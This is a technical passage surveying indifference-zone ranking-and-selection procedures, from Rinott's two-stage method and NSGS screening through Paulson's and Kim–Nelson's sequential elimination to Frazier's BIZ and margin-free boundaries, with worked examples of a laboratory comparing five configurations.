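| 50 | 3.24 | 168 |

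Starting with 5 measurements instead of 20 adds an average of 176 measurements to the total. A first stage of about n₀ = 20 gives most of the benefit of a larger one. Even with a very large n₀, the formula would require about 160 measurements, compared with Bechhofer's 150, because Slepian's inequality does not account for the correlation between the comparisons.

A small first stage also makes the sample size less predictable. With n₀ = 5, the middle 95% of possible sample sizes runs from about 44 to 1,000 for the same configuration. With n₀ = 20, the range is 86 to 318. A laboratory with a limited budget may find the wider spread a bigger problem than the higher average.

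A large first stage wastes measurements on systems that turn out to have low variance, since Nᵢ can't be less than n₀. If the laboratory had started with 150 of each configuration, it would have taken about 60 more measurements of A than the procedure required. The best n₀ depends on the unknown variances, so no single value suits every problem.

### Where the procedure wastes samples

Like Bechhofer's procedure, Rinott's usually takes more samples than it needs because it sets sample sizes for the slippage configuration, which Chen and Kelton say users rarely encounter. It also doesn't use the first-stage means to set sample sizes. Suppose that after 20 measurements each, the five configurations average 25 (A), 37 (B), 28 (C), 41 (D) and 45 (E). A is 20 points behind E, but the laboratory must still measure A another 71 times.

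Chen and Kelton replace δ with a larger number for systems that are far behind. When searching for the highest mean, they would take a lower confidence limit for the leader's true mean, subtract the other system's sample mean, and use the difference if it exceeds δ. In the example, E's lower limit is about 35, so A's margin becomes 10 points and its sample shrinks from 91 to 23. However, the sample sizes now depend on the first-stage means as well as the variances. Stein's theorem does not cover that case, so Rinott's proof no longer applies.

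### Screening before the second stage

*Simple Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* (Nelson and colleagues, 2001) introduced a procedure that uses the first-stage means without losing the guarantee. The procedure, known as NSGS after the authors' initials, uses the first-stage data to screen out uncompetitive systems and so avoids their second-stage samples, which are typically much larger. It divides the permitted error α equally between screening and selection.

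1. Choose 1 − α, δ and n₀. Find Rinott's h for a confidence of 1 − α/2, and let t be the (1 − α/2)^(1/(k−1)) quantile of the t distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom.
2. Take n₀ measurements of each system and compute the sample means and variances.
3. For each pair of systems, compute Wᵢⱼ = t√((Sᵢ² + Sⱼ²)/n₀). Keep system i if its sample mean is at least X̄ⱼ − max{0, Wᵢⱼ − δ} for every other system j.
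4. If only one system remains, pick it. Otherwise, apply Rinott's sample-size formula to the remaining systems, take the extra measurements and pick the highest overall average.

The screening step resembles Gupta's subset selection, with an allowance for each pair of systems based on the pair's estimated variances. The allowance can be smaller by δ because the guarantee only covers cases where the top system leads by at least δ. With unequal variances, the standardised difference between two sample means does not have an exact t distribution, but Banerjee's 1961 inequality shows that the t quantile with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom is still large enough. The inequalities of Slepian and Kimball then combine the bounds for the individual pairs.

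If every system got its second-stage sample, including those that the screening removes, the top system would have the highest overall average with probability at least 1 − α/2, because the sample sizes depend only on the variances. The top system also survives the screening with probability at least 1 − α/2. By the Bonferroni inequality, both events occur with probability at least 1 − α, and when they do, the procedure picks the top system, so the overall guarantee holds. Kim and Nelson report that other screening and two-stage selection procedures can be combined in the same way under mild conditions.

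In the example, t is 2.75 and h rises from 3.39 to 3.82. When the laboratory compares A with E, W is 18.2 points, so A needs an average of at least 45 − 13.2 = 31.8 to stay in. Its average is 25, so it drops out. C needs 29.8 and drops out with 28, while B needs 30.5 and stays in with 37. The laboratory then brings B up to 190 measurements, D to 283 and E to 395. With the 40 already taken on A and C, the total is 908, only 50 fewer than under Rinott's procedure.

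The saving is small because the higher h increases every survivor's sample by about 27%. If B had averaged 30 and dropped out too, the total would have been 738. If all five had survived, it would have been 1,217, well above Rinott's 958. Screening helps most when there are many systems and most are clearly behind.

### A use from 2026

*Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* adapts Yoon and Bekker's (2019) variant of Rinott's procedure. The variant updates the sample means and variances as it runs, and adds simulations only where they are still needed for the comparison. The paper uses its adapted version within simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly alters a schedule and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

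For one problem, assigning jobs to parallel machines, the search starts with 80 simulations of each of two schedules and aims for 80% confidence. A cap of 400 total simulations per comparison limits the running time but breaks the guarantee, and the search often reached it. The resulting schedules were about as good as those from always using 400 simulations and took less time to find, though repeated t-tests were faster still.

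Scores in preliminary runs without the cap were not significantly different. The paper suggests that wrong choices between close schedules matter little because simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse schedule anyway. This reasoning does not apply to a laboratory that selects once and investigates only the configuration it picks.

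## Sequential elimination from Paulson (1964) to Kim and Nelson (2001)

A laboratory that uses Rinott's procedure compares its configurations only once, after the last measurement, and NSGS adds only one earlier screening. If the laboratory checked after every measurement, it could drop a weak configuration as soon as the scores showed it was behind. Statisticians have studied such sequential methods since at least the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed them for hypothesis tests. But each check adds another chance of dropping the top configuration because of random variation, so the elimination rule has to limit the total probability of error across all checks.

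Paulson (1964), in *A Sequential Procedure for Selecting the Population with the Largest Mean*, gave such a rule for normal populations with a common variance, known or unknown. The known-variance version is simpler.

### Paulson's procedure

The procedure works in rounds. In each round, the laboratory takes one measurement of every system still in the running. After round r, it keeps system i only if

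X̄ᵢ(r) ≥ (highest surviving sample mean) − max{0, a/r − λ}

Here X̄ᵢ(r) is the average of system i's first r measurements, and a and λ are constants, with λ between 0 and δ. The allowance a/r − λ is large at first, when a few hard tasks can lower a good system's average, and shrinks as r grows. Once r exceeds a/λ, the allowance is zero and only the system with the highest sample mean survives, so the procedure always ends.

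Kim and Nelson derive the guarantee by splitting the error into pairs. If the top system k drops out, some surviving rival has moved far enough ahead of it. That rival would also have beaten it in a contest between only the two of them. By the Bonferroni inequality, therefore,

P(system k drops out) ≤ sum over the k − 1 rivals of P(rival i beats system k in a two-system contest)

It is enough to hold each term on the right to α/(k − 1), or 1.25% for each of the four rivals in the example.

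In the two-system contest, rival i beats system k when X̄ᵢ(r) − X̄ₖ(r) exceeds a/r − λ. Adding λ to both sides and multiplying by r turns this into a condition on a running total:

(Xᵢ₁ − Xₖ₁ + λ) + … + (Xᵢᵣ − Xₖᵣ + λ) > a

In the preference zone, each term has a mean of at most −(δ − λ), which is negative. The total therefore drifts downwards on average, and the rival wins only if chance pushes the total above a.

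Let V be the variance of the difference between two systems' scores, which is 2σ² when the measurements are independent. For a total T(r) of independent normal terms with mean −m and variance V, the crossing bound is

P(T(r) exceeds a in any round, however late) ≤ exp(−2ma/V)

The proof uses the quantity exp(2mT(r)/V). By the formula for the mean of the exponential of a normal variable, its expected value stays at 1 from round to round. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. Such a gambler ever reaches a fortune of c with probability at most 1/c. The total T(r) exceeds a exactly when this fortune exceeds exp(2ma/V), so the probability that it ever does is at most exp(-2ma/V).

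Putting m = δ − λ and setting the bound equal to α/(k − 1) gives the constant:

a = V ln((k − 1)/α) / (2(δ − λ))

The bound covers any number of rounds, so the laboratory can look at the scores after each one without weakening the stated confidence.

The user still has to choose λ. *The tradeoff between sampling and switching* (Hong and Nelson, 2005) reports that Paulson recommended δ/4. For the five configurations, with σ = 20 and a margin of 5 points, this gives a = 467. A configuration whose average stays 5 points behind the leader's drops out in round 75, one that stays 20 points behind drops out in round 22, and the procedure must end by round 374. With λ = δ/2, the procedure must end by round 281, but the two eliminations happen later, in rounds 94 and 32. A small λ therefore suits problems with clear gaps, while a larger one limits the number of rounds when two systems are close.

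### The triangular region

Two systems can be followed on a graph. Let D(r) be the total, over the first r rounds, of the top system's score minus the rival's. Multiplying Paulson's rule by r shows that both systems stay in as long as

−(a − λr) ≤ D(r) ≤ a − λr

On a plot of D(r) against r, the two limits are straight lines that start at a and −a, meet at r = a/λ, and form a triangle with the vertical axis. D(r) starts at zero and climbs by an average of 5 per round if the top system leads by 5 points. The rival drops out if D(r) leaves the triangle through the upper edge, and the top system drops out, which is the error, if D(r) leaves through the lower edge.

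Paulson's bound overstates this error. It counts every path that ever crosses the line along the lower edge, including paths that had already left through the upper edge and paths that cross the line only after the triangle has closed. Fabian (1974), in *Note on Anderson's Sequential Procedures with Triangular Boundary*, gave simple expressions for the probability of a correct decision at certain values of λ and pointed out that they improve Paulson's bounds. For λ = δ/2, the error in a pair with a true lead of δ is

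½ exp(−δa/V)

which is exactly half of Paulson's bound.

The calculation treats D as a Brownian motion with drift, a continuous random path whose change over any time interval is normal, with variance proportional to the interval's length. Mathematicians know a lot about how likely such paths are to cross straight lines. When the scores are normal, D(r) has exactly the distribution of a Brownian path observed at times 1, 2, 3 and so on. The only approximation is to treat the path as if the laboratory observed it continuously.

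The factor of one half comes from comparing a true lead of δ with an exact tie. If D(r) = d, the differences observed so far are exp[(δd − δ²r/2)/V] times as likely under the lead as under the tie. On the lower edge, d = −a + δr/2, so the terms in r cancel and the ratio is exp(−δa/V) wherever the path leaves. Under a tie, the path leaves through the lower edge with probability ½, by symmetry. Multiplying by the ratio gives a probability of ½ exp(−δa/V) under a lead of δ, and a larger lead makes it smaller.

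A laboratory sees D(r) only after whole rounds, so the path could cross the upper edge and return unnoticed between two rounds, then later leave through the lower edge. Kim and Nelson cite a 1980 result by Jennison and colleagues that, under very general conditions, observing the path at separate times does not raise the error probability. For λ = δ/2, this follows from the comparison with a tie. When the laboratory first sees the path outside the lower edge, the path has usually gone some way past it, and the likelihood ratio there is smaller than exp(−δa/V). A tie still gives the two sides equal chances, so the error is at most ½ exp(−δa/V), however the laboratory spaces its checks.

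In papers from 1988 and 1991, Hartmann used Fabian's kind of bound in Paulson's procedure. As Hong and Nelson describe it, he also replaced the Bonferroni inequality with a product of the pairwise success probabilities. In the example, the product raises each rival's permitted error only from 1.25% to 1.27%. The sharper crossing bound has a larger effect. With σ known and λ = δ/2, it moves the latest possible end from round 281 to round 237, and a configuration 5 points behind is eliminated at round 79 instead of round 94.

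### The Kim–Nelson procedure

Hartmann's versions still required all systems to have the same variance. Kim and Nelson (2001) removed that requirement in *A fully sequential procedure for indifference-zone selection in simulation*, which Fan and colleagues call the major milestone in bringing sequential selection to computer simulation. The procedure, usually called KN, has four steps.

1. Choose the confidence 1 − α, the margin δ and a first-stage size n₀ of at least 2. Compute η = ½[(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1] and h² = 2η(n₀ − 1).
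2. Take n₀ measurements of each system. For every pair of systems i and l, compute Sᵢₗ², the sample variance of the n₀ paired differences Xᵢⱼ − Xₗⱼ. Set r = n₀.
3. Keep system i only if X̄ᵢ(r) ≥ X̄ₗ(r) − Wᵢₗ(r) for every other surviving system l, where Wᵢₗ(r) = max{0, (δ/2r)(h²Sᵢₗ²/δ² − r)}.
4. If one system remains, pick it. Otherwise take one more measurement of each survivor, increase r by 1 and return to step 3.

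The sample variance in step 2 has the usual form, with the differences centred on their own average:

Sᵢₗ² = (1/(n₀ − 1)) × sum over j = 1, …, n₀ of [Xᵢⱼ − Xₗⱼ − (X̄ᵢ(n₀) − X̄ₗ(n₀))]²

The allowance Wᵢₗ(r) is again a/r − λ, with λ = δ/2 and a = h²Sᵢₗ²/(2δ). Because a depends on Sᵢₗ², each pair has its own triangle, which closes at r = h²Sᵢₗ²/δ² and is larger for pairs with noisier differences.

The formula for η follows from Fabian's bound. With this value of a, the error for a pair, given the variance estimate, is at most

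½ exp(−η(n₀ − 1)Sᵢₗ²/V)

The ratio (n₀ − 1)Sᵢₗ²/V has a chi-squared distribution with n₀ − 1 degrees of freedom, whatever V is. Averaging the exponential over that distribution gives

½(1 + 2η)^(−(n₀ − 1)/2)

and η is the value that makes this equal to α/(k − 1). Adding up the k − 1 pairs gives α.

As in Stein's argument, the proof requires the variance estimate to be independent of the path the laboratory then observes. For normal data, the first-stage variances are independent of the first-stage totals and all later measurements, but not of the individual first-stage scores. The procedure therefore keeps Sᵢₗ² fixed after the first stage and starts screening only in round n₀.

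Because the procedure uses only paired differences, the laboratory may give every configuration the same tasks in the same order. The corresponding technique in simulation is called common random numbers. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances of the two scores minus twice their covariance, so if tasks that are hard for one configuration are also hard for the others, the differences vary less than they would with separate tasks. If scores on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, V falls from 800 to 400 and every triangle closes in half as many rounds. The user does not have to know the correlation, since Sᵢₗ² already reflects it, and the Bonferroni inequality holds whatever the dependence between pairs, but Rinott's proof requires independent systems.

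### The running example

With five configurations, 95% confidence and n₀ = 20, η is 0.237 and h² is about 9.0. If the configurations get separate tasks and every variance estimate equals its true value, Sᵢₗ² is 800 for each pair. The triangle then closes after about 289 rounds, and the allowance is 721/r − 2.5 points.

| Round | Allowance (points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33.6 |
| 50 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 4.7 |
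| 150 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.1 |
| 289 | 0 |

If the gap between two sample means always equaled the true gap, a configuration 5 points behind the top one would drop out after about 97 rounds, one 10 points behind after about 58, and one 20 points behind after about 33. Bechhofer's single-stage design, with σ known, takes 150 measurements of each configuration, and Rinott's procedure takes 184 on average.

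In the slippage configuration, all four rivals are 5 points behind. If every rival followed the average path, the procedure would measure five systems for 97 rounds, or 485 measurements, compared with 750 for the single-stage design. But after 97 rounds, D(r) has a mean of 485 and a standard deviation of about 279, so some rivals are eliminated early and others last much longer than 97 rounds.

The first-stage results used earlier for Rinott's procedure and NSGS, in which E led with an average of 45 and A came last with 25, also illustrate elimination with unequal variances. No system is eliminated at once, because the allowances are still too wide. If the sample means stayed the same, A would be eliminated in round 33, C in round 50, B in round 86 and D in round 161, leaving E as the winner. This would take 491 measurements, compared with 958 for Rinott's procedure and 908 for NSGS. B would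 eliminate A slightly before E could, because B's scores vary less than E's, even though E is further ahead of A.

A small first stage increases the number of samples the procedure needs, as it did for Rinott's procedure. The next table shows the effect for five configurations with a true standard deviation of 20 points.

| First-stage size n₀ | h² | Triangle closes (rounds) | System 5 points behind drops out (rounds) |
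|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.3 | 682 | 228 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 366 | 122 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 289 | 97 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 255 | 85 |

If σ were known, the triangle would close in round 237, so at n₀ = 20 the uncertainty about the variances adds about a fifth to the maximum number of rounds. A first stage of 50 rounds shortens the hardest comparisons further but wastes measurements on any configuration that the procedure would have eliminated after 30 or 40.

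### When elimination takes more samples

A comparison between two nearly equal configurations can run to round 289, almost twice the single-stage sample per configuration. Random variation usually takes the path out of the triangle well before then, but the laboratory can't count on it. If only the top two are close and the other three are 20 points behind, a comparison that runs to round 289 brings the total to about 677 measurements, still below the single-stage total of 750. If all five are nearly tied, the total could reach 1,445. These long runs occur mostly in the indifference zone, so the laboratory may take the most measurements when the correct-selection guarantee does not apply.

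The total also varies from run to run, which makes it hard to plan for. After the first stage, the laboratory can calculate when each triangle will close, but this gives only an upper limit on the total.

Frequent checks also require a wider allowance early on. In round 20, KN's allowance is 33.6 points, while NSGS, which screens only once, needs 12.4 points for the same variances. A configuration that trails by 20 points after the first stage therefore drops out immediately under NSGS but lasts about another 13 rounds under KN.

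With more systems, the permitted error for each pair is smaller, so the triangle takes longer to close. With 500 configurations and n₀ = 20, it would close in round 882 instead of round 289. Adding up hundreds of pairwise errors also considerably overstates the true error. Even so, Kim and Nelson report that the procedure works well with as many as 500 systems, probably because most systems in a large set are far behind the best and are eliminated early. They note that large sets of alternatives usually come from combining settings of several variables, so the means tend to be spread out.

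KN still sets its constants for a system exactly δ behind the best. Hong (2006) groups it with Rinott's procedure because both allocate enough samples to keep the guarantee in the slippage configuration. Elimination shortens comparisons with systems that are far behind, but it does not change the worst case that determines the size of the triangle.

### Reported sample sizes

Kim and Nelson compare the procedure with NSGS on a simulation of five inventory policies. Under each policy, the firm waits until stock falls below a reorder level, then orders enough to reach a target level. The best policy is the one with the lowest expected monthly cost over 30 months. The margin is $1,000, the confidence is 95%, and the first stage has 10 simulations of each policy. The true costs can be calculated for this problem, and the best policy, number 2, costs $112,742 a month, $1,434 less than the runner-up.

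| Policy | True monthly cost | Simulations, NSGS | Simulations, KN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $114,176 | 209 | 98 |
| 2 | $112,742 | 349 | 98 |
| 3 | $130,550 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | $130,699 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | $147,382 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 588 | 232 |

Both procedures picked policy 2. NSGS eliminated policy 3 after the first stage, six simulations sooner than KN did, but its fixed second stage took 538 further simulations of the two leading policies. KN needed 176 to separate them. These totals come from a single run, and another could have produced quite different ones.

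Hong and Nelson ran the same example 1,000 times. KN took an average of 235.7 simulations and picked the best policy in 99.8% of runs, so the single run was typical. Rinott's procedure took an average of 1,033.1 and picked the best policy every time. Both did better than 95% partly because the true lead is larger than the margin.

They also compared the two procedures on ten artificial systems with normal data and equal variances. The first stage was 10 samples per system, and the margin was about 0.32 standard deviations, a little wider than the running example's 0.25. Across 1,000 repetitions in the slippage configuration, KN took an average of 977 samples in total and Rinott's procedure took 1,845. When the means were spread out in steps of δ, KN's average fell to 427 and Rinott's stayed at 1,845.

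They tested a related procedure of their own with each error bound, and it exceeded its 95% target for correct selection with both. In the slippage configuration with ten systems, it picked the top one in 99.3% of runs with Paulson's bound and 98.6% with Fabian's. With two systems, the figures were 97.4% and 96.5%. Since the excess grows with the number of systems, part of it probably comes from how the pairwise errors are combined, which Fabian's bound does not change.

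### Dependent and non-normal data

The proof requires rounds that are independent and normally distributed, but many simulations produce output that is neither. In a queue, one customer's long wait tends to lengthen the next customer's, and the waiting times are far from normally distributed. The usual remedy is to average long blocks of output and treat each average as one observation. Kim and Nelson point out that blocks of several thousand outputs are common, so a procedure that checks once per block may have to generate thousands of outputs before dropping a system that is clearly behind.

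*On the asymptotic validity of fully sequential selection procedures for steady-state simulation* (Kim and Nelson, 2006) develops procedures for systems ranked by their long-run average performance and proves them valid in the limit of large samples, with a single-server queue as an example. If the true gaps stayed fixed as the samples grew, almost any procedure would pick the top system with a probability approaching 100%, so the limit would not show whether a procedure delivers 95%. Kim and Nelson therefore let the margin and the true gaps shrink to zero together, as their earlier tutorial explains. The required samples then grow, but the problem stays hard and the probability of a correct selection tends to a meaningful value below 100%.

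Over a long enough run, the running total of differences again behaves like Brownian motion, even if the differences are dependent and non-normal, provided that the dependence fades with time. V must then include the covariances between successive outputs, because dependent outputs carry less information than independent ones. The guarantee becomes an approximation that improves as the margin gets smaller relative to the noise, but a user can't learn from it how close the confidence is to 95% at any particular sample size.

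Hong and Nelson tested their own multi-stage procedure on strongly skewed data, again with ten systems in the slippage configuration. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and is zero for the normal. Correct selections fell from 98.6% with normal data to 96.7% at a skewness of 1.8, 93.2% at 4.0 and 88.8% at 6.2. The error bounds are therefore loose enough to allow for moderate departures from normality, but not extreme ones.

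Rare successes produce this kind of data. If the laboratory scored each attempt only as a success or a failure and the configurations succeeded 5% of the time, the scores would have a skewness of about 4.1. Two given configurations would also have a 13% chance of both failing all of their first 20 attempts. Their estimated variance would then be zero, the triangle would be closed from the start, and the first success by either one would eliminate the other. A laboratory in this position needs a much larger first stage, or needs to give credit for partial progress in its scoring.

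### The cost of switching between systems

KN takes one measurement from each surviving system in every round, so it switches between systems repeatedly. In simulation, a switch involves saving the state and output of one model, loading the program for another and restoring its state. *An Indifference-Zone Selection Procedure with Minimum Switching and Sequential Sampling* (Hong and Nelson, 2003) notes that this can require orders of magnitude more computing effort than generating a sample. When each switch was counted as 100 samples in the inventory example, KN used an average total of 19,306 sample-equivalents, compared with 2,033 for Rinott's procedure.

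Their 2005 paper offers two alternatives with the correct-selection guarantee. The minimum-switching procedure first takes the maximum number of samples from the leader, then samples the runner-up one at a time until one of the two is eliminated. The multi-stage procedure takes a block of samples from each system and uses the relative cost of a switch to set the length of the next block. The table shows average total costs, in units of one sample, for the ten systems with spread-out means.

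| Cost of one switch | Rinott | KN | Minimum-switching | Multi-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,865 | 763 | 1,000 | 478 |
| 10 | 2,045 | 3,792 | 1,167 | 693 |
| 100 | 3,845 | 34,084 | 2,835 | 2,575 |
| 1,000 | 21,845 | 337,000 | 19,510 | 19,327 |

The average numbers of samples and switches imply that KN loses its advantage over Rinott's procedure in this case once a switch takes more effort than about 4.5 samples. In the slippage configuration, KN saves fewer samples and switches more often, so it loses its advantage once a switch takes more effort than about one sample.

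In *A sequential procedure for neighborhood selection-of-the-best in optimization via simulation*, Pichitlamken, Nelson and Hong (2006) adapted sequential elimination to searches that repeatedly return to the same systems. Their version reuses samples stored from earlier visits, even when some systems have more than others.

Parallel computing and slow results raise similar problems. KN has to compare all the survivors after every round, so machines working on separate systems can't run independently as they can under Rinott's procedure. Kim and Nelson give the example of a blood pressure drug trial, where it would be absurd to treat one patient per drug and wait for the results before recruiting the next. A laboratory whose expert graders take a week to return scores would have to wait a week in every round.

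Such a laboratory can check less often. The argument about the lower edge of the triangle does not depend on the spacing of the checks, so the guarantee still holds if the laboratory screens only after every 20th round. On the average path, a configuration 5 points behind would drop out after 100 rounds instead of 97, and one 20 points behind after 40 instead of 33. The laboratory would take a few more measurements of each configuration but wait for results about one-twentieth as often.

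## Cutting the excess samples and removing the margin (2005–2021)

Users of the sequential procedures usually get more confidence than they ask for, as Hong and Nelson's tests showed even in the slippage configuration. In *A Fully Sequential Elimination Procedure for Indifference-Zone Ranking and Selection*, Frazier (2014) attributes part of this to loose error bounds and describes the resulting quality as "much higher than requested". The extra accuracy is harmless in itself but requires more measurements. Later researchers tried to eliminate these extra measurements, and some also removed the margin.

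### Three causes of the excess

Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier report how Wang and Kim (2013) ranked three causes of excess sampling. Planning for the slippage configuration causes the most, followed by using the Bonferroni inequality, and then by treating the running total of scores as a continuous path.

*Selecting the Best by Comparing Simulated Systems in a Group of Three* (Dieker and Kim, 2012) shows the size of the first effect. With 25 systems and a 95% target, its procedure picked the top system in 95.0% of runs in the slippage configuration and in 99.9% when the means were spread out in steps of δ.

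The Bonferroni inequality overstates the error because it counts some failures more than once. If the most dangerous configuration draws a run of hard tasks, it may fall behind three rivals at once. The laboratory makes one wrong selection, but the inequality counts three. This overcounting grows with the number of configurations. In Bechhofer's single-stage design, using the inequality adds 11 measurements per configuration when there are five configurations and more than 45 when there are 100.

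The third cause is overshoot, which is how far a path is past the edge of the triangle when the laboratory first sees it outside. In the running example, the difference between two configurations' totals typically changes by 28 points in a round, and the average overshoot is about 16 points. The overshoot lowers the error for a pair from the permitted 1.25% to about 1.1%.

The first cause is inherent in the guarantee, so most attempts to save samples replaced the Bonferroni inequality instead.

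### Comparisons with Bayesian procedures

Branke, Chick and Schmidt (2005), in *New Developments in Ranking and Selection*, checked how closely the error a user gets matches the error they asked for. They ran each combination of problem and procedure 100,000 times. To represent the indifference-zone approach, they used KN++, a version of the Kim–Nelson procedure that updates its variance estimates as scores arrive.

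How closely KN++'s actual error rate matched the rate the user had allowed depended heavily on the margin. In one test, five systems had means 0.5 apart. With a margin well below 0.5, KN++ made far fewer errors than allowed and took many more samples than necessary.

On these evenly spaced means, KN++ was competitive with the Bayesian procedures when a small margin was combined with a larger permitted error. But a user would have to know the true gaps to choose such settings, and the advantage disappeared when Branke and colleagues drew the means at random.

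They preferred procedures that use a Bayesian model to decide which system to measure next. These procedures stop when the selected system's mean is expected to fall below the top system's by a small enough amount. They usually needed fewer samples than KN++ and came closer to the requested accuracy, although KN++ did better in some cases, such as when two systems had close means. However, Fan and colleagues note that Bayesian procedures typically don't guarantee a frequentist probability of correct selection, so a laboratory that wants that guarantee needs another way to save samples.

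### Frazier's Bayes-inspired procedure

Frazier's BIZ procedure uses a Bayesian calculation to provide a frequentist guarantee. It computes each system's probability of being the top one, assuming that the true means are in the slippage configuration and that every system is equally likely to be on top. The user does not have to believe this assumption, because the procedure uses it only to decide when to eliminate systems and when to stop.

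Suppose that all systems have the same known variance σ², and let Tᵢ be the total of system i's scores so far. The probability for system i is

qᵢ = exp(δTᵢ/σ²) / (sum of exp(δTₗ/σ²) over all surviving systems l)

This formula follows from the normal density. If system i has mean m + δ and the others have mean m, the likelihood of the scores is exp(δTᵢ/σ²) times a factor that is the same whichever system has the higher mean. Scaling the probabilities to add up to one cancels that factor, including the unknown m.

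The common-variance version works as follows.

1. Set a target P = 1 − α and an elimination threshold c = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(k−1)).
2. Take one measurement of each surviving system and compute the probabilities qᵢ.
3. If the largest probability is at least P, stop and pick that system.
4. If the smallest probability is at most c, eliminate that system, divide P by 1 − qᵢ and recompute the probabilities for the survivors. Repeat this step until every remaining probability exceeds c, then return to step 2.

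For five configurations and 95% confidence, c is 1.27%. Suppose the laboratory knows that σ is 20 and first applies the rule after 20 rounds, with the same averages as in the earlier examples.

| Configuration | Average | Probability of being on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.4% |
| B | 37 | 8.9% |
| C | 28 | 0.9% |
| D | 41 | 24.1% |
| E | 45 | 65.6% |

A and C drop out, the target rises from 95% to 96.3%, and sampling continues with B, D and E. Under the Kim–Nelson triangle for known variances, the allowed deficit in round 20 would still be 27 points, so all five systems would remain.

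The rising target keeps the total error at α. When A drops out, the probability that the top system is still among the survivors is 1 minus A's q. The procedure divides the target by this number, so the two still multiply to 95%. If the procedure could stop exactly when the leader's probability reached the target, it would succeed with probability exactly 95% under the assumed slippage configuration. This is an average over the five systems that might be on top, but the procedure treats all five alike, so the probability is the same for each and is therefore also a frequentist probability.

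Because the probabilities cover all survivors together, a bad run by the top system counts as one error, not several. The procedure also tracks how much of the permitted 5% error it has used. Eliminating A used only 0.4%, whereas a procedure based on the Bonferroni inequality would have set aside 1.25% for A regardless, so more remains for the closer comparisons.

Frazier proved that with continuous observation, the guarantee holds throughout the preference zone, with equality in the worst cases. When samples are taken in whole rounds, some overshoot remains, so the bound is almost tight but not exactly. Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier report that in his experiments the procedure took significantly fewer samples than KN, especially with many systems.

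The exact guarantee requires measurements that are normal and independent across systems. The variances must also be known and either equal or related by whole-number multiples, which Toscano-Palmerin and Frazier call unrealistic. They proved that, for a slightly modified version of the procedure, the guarantee holds in the limit as δ and the gaps between the means shrink together, provided the variances are known and finite. This result covers non-normal data and arbitrary unequal variances. For unknown variances they offer only a conjecture and supporting experiments, so a laboratory that has to estimate its variances has no proven guarantee from this procedure.

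### Comparing three or more systems at once

KN follows the difference between two systems' totals and checks whether it has left a triangle. Kim and Dieker (2011) compared three systems at once. Two differences describe this whole comparison, so the scores trace a path in a plane. Their procedure follows this path until it leaves a circle, then eliminates the system with the lowest average.

Their 2012 procedure replaces the circle with an ellipse to handle unequal variances. They compared it with a pairwise procedure by Wang and Kim, which they call the most efficient one proven to work when variances are known. The next table gives the average total number of samples with equal variances, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.3 standard deviations.

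| Systems | Pairs, slippage | Threes, slippage | Pairs, spread-out means | Threes, spread-out means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 134 | 135 | 106 | 107 |
| 5 | 292 | 252 | 192 | 153 |
| 10 | 693 | 547 | 306 | 218 |
| 25 | 2,044 | 1,444 | 479 | 311 |

In the slippage configuration, comparing in threes saved 14% of the samples with five systems and 29% with 25. But the procedure has no formal guarantee. When the rivals' variances increased from one system to the next, it picked the top system in only 87.4% of runs with 25 systems. With unequal variances, setting the ellipse also requires knowing which system is best, and Dieker and Kim supplied that information in their experiments.

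Dieker and Kim (2021), in *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion*, extended the idea to all the survivors at once. For equal known variances, they compute

S = (sum of (Tᵢ − T̄)² over the survivors) / σ²

where T̄ is the average of the survivors' totals. When S exceeds a limit, they eliminate the system with the lowest average and check the remaining ones against a new limit. Geometrically, sampling continues while the point that represents the survivors' totals, measured from their average, stays inside a sphere.

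They could calculate the chance of losing the top system in the first elimination fairly accurately. Later eliminations are harder to analyse because the path no longer starts from the centre of the sphere, so they set the limits for those by fitting a curve to a million simulated runs. They call the procedure "ultimately heuristic".

In all their tests, it still came close to the requested 90% or exceeded it. With equal known variances and thousands of systems, it used less than a third as many samples as KN. BIZ did about equally well in those tests.

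The differences were larger when the variances were unknown and unequal. With 8,192 systems in the slippage configuration, KN took more than four times as many samples as the spherical procedure in one test and six times as many in another. BIZ's sample counts were closer to those of the spherical procedure, which took up to 30% fewer samples than BIZ in the slippage configuration and up to 63% fewer in one test with spread-out means. BIZ took slightly fewer samples than the spherical procedure in another test with spread-out means.

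Part of KN's disadvantage in these tests comes from its variance estimates, not from the sphere. KN fixed its estimates after 30 measurements, while the other two procedures kept updating theirs. With 8,192 systems, fixing the estimates that early is enough on its own to make KN's triangles nearly 50% longer than they would be with known variances.

These methods assume independent systems, so unlike KN, they don't allow a laboratory to give every configuration the same tasks. With five configurations, sharing tasks may save more samples than these methods do.

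### A boundary without a margin

Even without the Bonferroni inequality, the user has to set δ before seeing any scores. Fan and Hong (2014), in *A Frequentist Selection-of-the-Best Procedure Without Indifference Zone*, point out that this is difficult because nobody knows the true gap. A user who chooses a very small δ to be safe will take too many samples. A δ that suits the top two systems is still too small for comparisons with systems far behind them.

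Their solution relies on running totals growing faster when two systems truly differ. Let D(r) be the total difference between two systems' scores after r rounds. If the true gap is Δ, D(r) grows by Δ per round on average. If the gap is zero, D(r) fluctuates around zero. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about the largest fluctuations of random sums, it stays within a constant multiple of √(r log log r) in the long run.

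A boundary that grows faster than √(r log log r) but slower than r can therefore separate the two cases. With a suitable constant, a path with no gap will probably stay inside forever, while a path with any gap, however small, must eventually leave. Fan and Hong eliminate the system that is behind when D(r) goes outside

±√(V × [c + ln(r + 1)] × (r + 1)), where c = 2 ln((k − 1)/(2α))

V is again the variance of the difference between two scores, and c is 7.38 for five configurations at 95% confidence. The region opens to the right, so unlike KN's triangle, it has no round at which it closes.

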